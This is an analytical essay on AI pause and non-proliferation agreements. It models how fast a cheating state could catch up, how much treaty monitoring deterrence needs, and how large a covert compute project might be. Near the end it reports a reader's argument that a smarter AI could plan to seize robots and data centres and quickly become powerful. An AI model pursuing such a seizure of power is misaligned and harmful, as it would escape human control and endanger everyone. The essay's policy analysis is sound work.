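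The post's main argument for transparency is that it makes AI easier to govern. Outside scientists could look for dangers without knowing in advance what to ask for, and rival companies could point out violations as they happened. Transparency would also keep the compliant party's algorithms level with any advances its rival made openly.

If both sides publish their declared research, only secret work gives a cheat a private advantage. Suppose each side does one unit of declared research and the cheat uses its 20% surplus to do another 0.2 units in secret. The rival can draw on 2 units and the cheat on 2.2. If doubling research effort makes progress 1.5 times as fast, the cheat progresses about 6% faster and gains one month in 18, compared with up to six months if only its rival publishes.

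Whoever leads now would lose the most. The Planned Obsolescence post acknowledges that American companies would have to give up extremely valuable intellectual property and that the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China. Another large part of that lead comes from compute, which Plan A would also regulate. The post therefore expects a weaker arrangement in practice, with outside auditors examining each company's work. Auditors could detect forbidden research, but they would not share a company's permitted discoveries with its rivals, so a difference in algorithms could persist or grow.

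Openness also gives the newest methods to every hidden project, including those in countries outside the agreement. Scher's list includes the opposite policy of guarding today's algorithms and data, so that outsiders can learn only from open-source developers, who are perhaps several months behind the frontier. Secrecy suits an agreement that stops research, because the compliant party has little new to learn and a hidden project starts with older methods. If research continues, secrecy removes the main way followers have kept up.

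## How long the other side has to respond

A secret advance that nobody can copy still fails if the other side discovers it in time and restarts its own research. Two analyses from 2026 give very different estimates of how long that side has. In Gan's model of a pause between two AI powers, a cheating follower catches up with the leader within a year. The AI Futures Project expects a secret project under Plan A to need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The estimates differ mainly because the cheat has different resources and a different goal in each analysis.

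### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

In Gan's model both sides stop capability research, and then the follower secretly starts again. Its own research adds an amount a to its capability each month. Diffusion from the leader also closes a fraction δ of the capability gap G each month. Because the leader is standing still, the gap shrinks at the rate

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

and reaches zero after the catch-up time

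T* = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Suppose the gap is 100 units, the follower's own research covers 3.4 units a month, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month. At first the follower gains 16.7 units a month. If that was also the leader's speed before it stopped, the follower is six months behind. But it needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to learn from the leader as the gap shrinks. The first 50 units take 3.8 months and the last 50 take 8.2.

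Gan's main example has the same six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan used them to calculate the strength of diffusion. In the full model, where research speeds up as models improve, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured this share, and it depends heavily on the assumed lead. Under the simple formula with a 12-month catch-up time, diffusion supplies 94% of progress if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch a paused United States in around six months, which would leave half as much time as the 12 months in Gan's example.

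The danger of being overtaken is much smaller if the leader keeps doing some research. The follower can never pass the leader if the leader advances at least as fast as the follower's own research would at the same capability. In Gan's example, the leader can do this with less than 1% of its compute because the follower's own research is so slow. Against a rival with equal compute and no need to copy, the leader would have to do research at full speed.

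### Why the time runs down during a pause

The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its research. In the full model, both sides keep accumulating chips during the pause. Compute doubles every six months, and since the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, research capacity doubles every year. The pause begins when AI can do all machine-learning engineering. A leader working at full speed from that point would reach the final milestone, an expert-level AI called TED-AI, in 18 months.

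A follower that cheats from the first day of the pause catches the leader after 12 months. If it waits a year, it starts with the same models but four times as many chips, and needs only 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months. Neither side's models change during the wait, so a government that watches only the capability gap would not notice that its time to respond has halved. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a breach would be in time if it began on the first day, but too late if it began a year later.

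Governments can lengthen the window somewhat. In Gan's simulations, halving the rate of diffusion raises the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it to 13.3 months. Protecting the leader's secrets helps more in this example because the follower depends heavily on them.

The accumulated chips are also dangerous if the agreement collapses and both sides race openly. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes this objection to Plan A, which pauses software progress from about 2030 while total compute grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and a day or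 less if it broke down in 2040. Plan A relies on deterrence, with each side able to destroy the other's chips if the deal failed.

### When the two sides are nearly equal

The follower in Gan's main example is weak. At the same capability, its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace, as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute. The next table shows the window, in months, that Gan calculates for stronger rivals, depending on when the cheating begins.

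| Cheating party | At the start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower in the main example | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Six months behind, half the leader's compute, no diffusion | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Six months behind, equal compute, no diffusion | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Equal in capability and compute, needs a 6-month lead | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Equal in capability and compute, needs a 12-month lead | 12.0 | 7.0 | 3.9 |
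| Equal in capability and compute, needs an 18-month lead | 18.0 | 11.2 | 6.5 |

A follower with as much compute as the leader makes up six months of progress in 4.4 months, because it now has more chips than the leader had when making that progress. It also doesn't slow down as it gets closer, since it doesn't rely on the leader for ideas.

If the two sides start with equal AI models, the cheat is ahead as soon as it makes any progress. The other side has no lead to give it time to respond, and monitoring can't catch the breach before the cheat gets ahead. The other side has time to respond only if a small lead is harmless and the cheat must first build a decisive one. Gan measures a decisive lead by how far a developer would get in its first 6, 12 or 18 months at full speed. Which of these three thresholds is right matters more than anything else in the table, but it is a military and political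 question that can't be settled with the model.

The United States and China are closer to the stronger rivals than to the weak follower. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, which would make the Chinese lab's research about half as fast at the same capability. Under Gan's equations, the catch-up time would then be 7.6 months for a lab six months behind and 4.5 months for one three months behind, even if the lab learned nothing from the leader.

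In the same equations, giving the follower 20% more compute than the leader, rather than the same amount, cuts its catch-up time from 4.4 months to 4.1, or by about ten days. Between equals, where the cheat needs a 12-month lead, the same 20% surplus shortens the window by about three weeks.

A treaty that limits the total number of chips would stop the response window from shrinking. If both sides' compute stayed at its first-day level, a follower six months behind with equal compute would need 5.1 months to catch up, whenever it started. Building the 12-month lead over a rival with equal compute would always take 17 months. A cap on the size of training runs would not stop the window from shrinking if the parties could keep building data centres, because they could later switch the new chips to forbidden research.

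### How much monitoring the window requires

Inspectors don't have to catch every breach in time to deter cheating. They only have to make it a bad bet. Gan assigns each government a payoff of 2.5 if both sides comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other side doesn't respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other side advances. If the other side discovers the breach in time, it restarts its research and the cheat gets only the payoff of a race. With p as the probability of discovery, cheating is worth

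3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p

This falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when p is about 32%.

Discoveries come at random in the model. If inspectors would discover a continuing breach at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they do so within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Setting this equal to 32% gives

m = 0.383 / w

so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. A 12-month window requires a rate of 0.032 a month, at which inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breach. After two years of the pause, when the window is 5.7 months, they would have to discover a breach within 15 months on average.

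Monitoring also costs money, and neither government will pay more than it gains from the agreement. Compliance by both sides is worth 1.5 more to each government than a race. Each pays 27 times m for monitoring, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 a month. At that rate, the window must be at least 6.9 months long to deter a breach. In the main example, the window falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9, and after that the monitoring needed for deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth.

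The date moves a great deal when the inputs change:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both sides would keep to the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both sides must do the same safety research, which makes cooperation safer | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
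| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

The pause in Gan's example lasts 36 months. Month 31.8 is the last in which a cheater could catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

Agreements between near equals need far more monitoring. Deterring a follower that has as much compute as the leader takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. That is more than either side would pay for, so the agreement could not begin. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could begin, but it would hold for only about the first five months. Between two equal powers, the agreement lasts 12.4 months if a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, but it cannot begin if a six-month lead is enough.

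Deterring a breach is also a much lower standard than preventing one. A government that cheats anyway, because it misjudges the odds or values victory more than Gan supposes, would succeed 68% of the time. To have a 90% chance of discovering a breach within a 12-month window, the other side would need six times as much monitoring as deterrence requires, which is more than three times what the two governments in the example would agree to pay for.

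### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs to illustrate the argument and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. Small changes to the payoffs have a large effect on the last workable month. In the main example, each side expects half of the control if both race, and the last workable month is 18.9. If the leader expects 55%, the follower gains less from the agreement and has more reason to cheat, so the last workable month falls to 10.8. If the leader expects 45%, it rises to 25.7.

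The risk of catastrophe matters even more. In the payoffs, it is 40% if both sides race and 10% if neither does. But in Gan's simulation of AI development, racing leads to catastrophe 80% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a completed three-year pause. With the simulation's figures, a leader that discovers a breach does better to keep waiting than to join a race that will probably kill everyone. The follower knows this, so monitoring can't deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the leader's threat to race to be believable, and the agreement works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If unrestrained development had a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of the 75% in the main calibration, the threat would be believable from the start. But the governments would then gain so little from cooperating that they would pay for enough monitoring only until month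 0.1.

The model also leaves out false alarms, disputes over ambiguous evidence and any second chance for a government that stops cheating. Gan notes that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier, while monitoring errors could make it harder. Readers can reasonably rely on the finding that the time to respond shrinks as chips accumulate, but not on any particular month the model gives.

The most important assumption is that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower passes it, but in the main calibration the leader still reaches the final milestone first after being passed. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader doesn't notice for the full 36 months. The follower passes the frozen frontier in month 12, but then has nobody to learn from and must rely on its own slow research. The leader restarts on schedule with three years of accumulated chips and reaches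 the final milestone in month 39.6, whereas the follower would have needed about 48 months.

Gan's equations imply that the follower would still have been ahead for about 26 months. Just before the leader restarted, the follower's lead would have equalled ten months of the leader's progress at full speed. If the follower could use that lead to disable the leader's data centres, the breach would be decisive. If all that matters is who builds the first TED-AI, a breach would gain this follower nothing.

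### The secret project in Plan A

In one branch of the Plan A scenario, China hides some chips before the deal and runs a secret project on them. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, the project would reach TED-AI in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. The pause takes full effect in 2030, and a race without the pause would have produced superintelligence in about 2031. The reader asked why a secret project would need more than ten years to do one year's work.

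The group replied that the secret project would have very little compute. In the branch, it has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. About half of the world total is used for AI research and development.

That is much less than the 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss in Astral Codex Ten's account of the plan. The group's supplement on covert projects explains most of the difference. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The upper end of this 80% interval is close to the 1.5% figure. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

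| Description | H100e | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the supplement's range | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Secret project in the scenario's branch | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median estimate | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| High end of the supplement's range | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
| All chips that inspectors might miss | 3 million | 1.5% |

The scenario's project is a third of the size that the group considers most likely, while 1.5% is close to the group's worst case. Astral Codex Ten also describes China as hiding 1.5% of its own compute, which would be a smaller amount. If China had a tenth of the world's chips, 1.5% of China's chips would be 300,000 H100e. A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox similarly puts about 99% of AI compute in large data centres that governments could declare.

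China may already have diverted more than the 500,000 H100e that the branch assumes. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. These chips are probably scattered among many owners, and evading American export controls is easier than hiding a data centre from inspectors with access to factory and customer records. Still, given this estimate, 500,000 seems modest for a determined state in 2029.

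### Whether a small project would need a decade

Most of the delay follows from the AI Futures Project's own figures. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reproduces a reply that puts a secret project's compute at about a thirtieth of what the leading labs had before the deal. If that describes the project with 500,000 H100e, a leading lab had about 15 million H100e, or 15% of the chips in AI research and development. If progress slows fivefold for each tenfold cut in compute, a project with a thirtieth of the compute would need about 11 years to do a year of the leading lab's work.

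The result depends heavily on the project's size. The same calculation gives five years for the median 1.5 million H100e and about three years for 3 million. These figures are rough because they extend one rule of thumb over a wide range and ignore the chance of discovery. They suggest that "north of a decade" fits the scenario's small project but is too optimistic for one that holds 1.5% of the world's chips.

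Gan's follower also has little compute of its own, equivalent to 1.7% of the leader's, yet it needs only a year. The contrast comes from three assumptions, and one can test each by changing it in Gan's equations while keeping the leader stopped.

| Gan's follower under different assumptions | Time to reach the frozen frontier | Time to reach TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips keep growing, diffusion continues | 1 year | 4 years |
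| Chips keep growing, no diffusion | 1.7 years | 4.1 years |
| Chips fixed, no diffusion | 3.2 years | 23 years |

In Gan's main case, the time to respond depends most on **what counts as decisive**. The leading side needs one year to pass a rival whose AI has stopped improving and four years to reach TED-AI. In Plan A, a secret project also has to beat legal AI that keeps improving until 2035 and that everyone can use.

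**Growth in the cheat's compute** matters most for how soon the cheat reaches TED-AI. Gan's follower secretly uses a national stock of chips that doubles every six months, whereas Plan A puts new chips under joint control as they leave the factory. A hidden project would then have only the chips it diverted before the deal, and those wear out. Without new chips, the follower needs 23 years to reach TED-AI instead of about four.

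**Leaked methods** shorten the time needed to catch up with a leader that has stopped, but they hardly affect the time to TED-AI in the table, because the leader is producing nothing new to leak. In Plan A, research continues in the open, so leaks could matter much more.

Gan's equations imply that a project with a thirtieth of the leader's compute would take about 14 years to reach TED-AI if it started level with the leader, its stock of chips stayed fixed and there were no leaks. This is close to the 13 years in Plan A's branch. The agreement is partly luck, because the two models start at different stages of AI progress, but it shows that they don't rest on conflicting views of how research works.

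The same equations apply to a party that exceeds a compute cap by 20%. Suppose the parties' chips are fixed and the cap equals the leader's compute when the pause began. If the cheating party can use only the hidden 20% for forbidden research, it reaches TED-AI about six years after the pause begins. If it can also secretly use its declared chips, it takes 2.4 years, compared with 2.6 using the declared chips alone. Inspecting how the declared chips are used therefore gives the compliant party more than three extra years to respond. If the declared chips are already open to misuse, finding the surplus adds about three months.

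### The debate over Plan A's estimate

Much of the criticism concerns algorithms, because Plan A's open research gives the secret project every new method. The AI Futures Project accepts this and tries to limit the benefit to the secret project by getting most legal progress from additional chips, which a hidden project can't copy. Companies also have less reason to invest in better algorithms if they must share them, and regulators restrict the most dangerous research. A reader of the announcement reported that co-author Romeo Dean had conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation, because transparency alone would not slow it enough.

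Another reader doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and described an agency swamped with complaints while companies copied a technique that nobody had properly examined. If the reader is right, the secret project's prospects improve a lot. Forethought guesses that training the first AI able to do all AI research would take 10²⁸ operations, which half a million H100e could perform in about eight months at their full rated speed. If somebody else published the methods the project lacked, being limited to this much hardware would not by itself delay TED-AI for a decade.

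The secret project would also want to use the legal AI models, which by the mid-2030s can match top human experts. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replies that monitoring how people use these models would make it very hard to have them do forbidden research undetected. Plan A's estimate therefore depends on inspectors monitoring model use as well as counting chips.

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States would very likely detect a secret project of this size, and expects lie detectors and better verification to remove any remaining doubt by 2040. One reader put the chance that spies would find a project at over 70% and expected the other side to bomb it, which might deter both governments from starting one. Another objected that governments that consider AI very dangerous will agree on a lower limit but still have an incentive to cheat, because each can gain power by secretly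 going somewhat above it.

People also disagree about what the secret AI could do once it existed. When a reader proposed dismantling the chip industry instead, the AI Futures Project answered that a hidden project could then be more dangerous. A project with 100,000 chips would matter little next to the AI that everyone has under Plan A, but after a shutdown it might come within a few years of automating AI research while nobody else had anything comparable. A reader replied that after a shutdown the secret AI would have to build factories and weapons from scratch, and the other side would see them. Under Plan A, the reader argued, the world would be full of robots and data centres, and a smarter AI could plan the seizure of a small part of them and quickly become powerful.

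The group says it remains substantially uncertain about the estimate and that further work could greatly improve the analysis. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing the plan. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can take over coding, and the group finds covert projects much more worrying if a deal begins once AI can already do so. An agreement that takes years to negotiate could easily start that late.

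A treaty built around a compute cap would lose much of Plan A's protection. Legal developers would have less compute, so the same 500,000 hidden H100e would be a larger share of the total. More of these developers' progress would also come from algorithms, which a hidden project could use if they leaked. Even so, some readers prefer to restrict chips heavily and let algorithms improve slowly, and the AI Futures Project counts this among the few plans that might be as good as its own.
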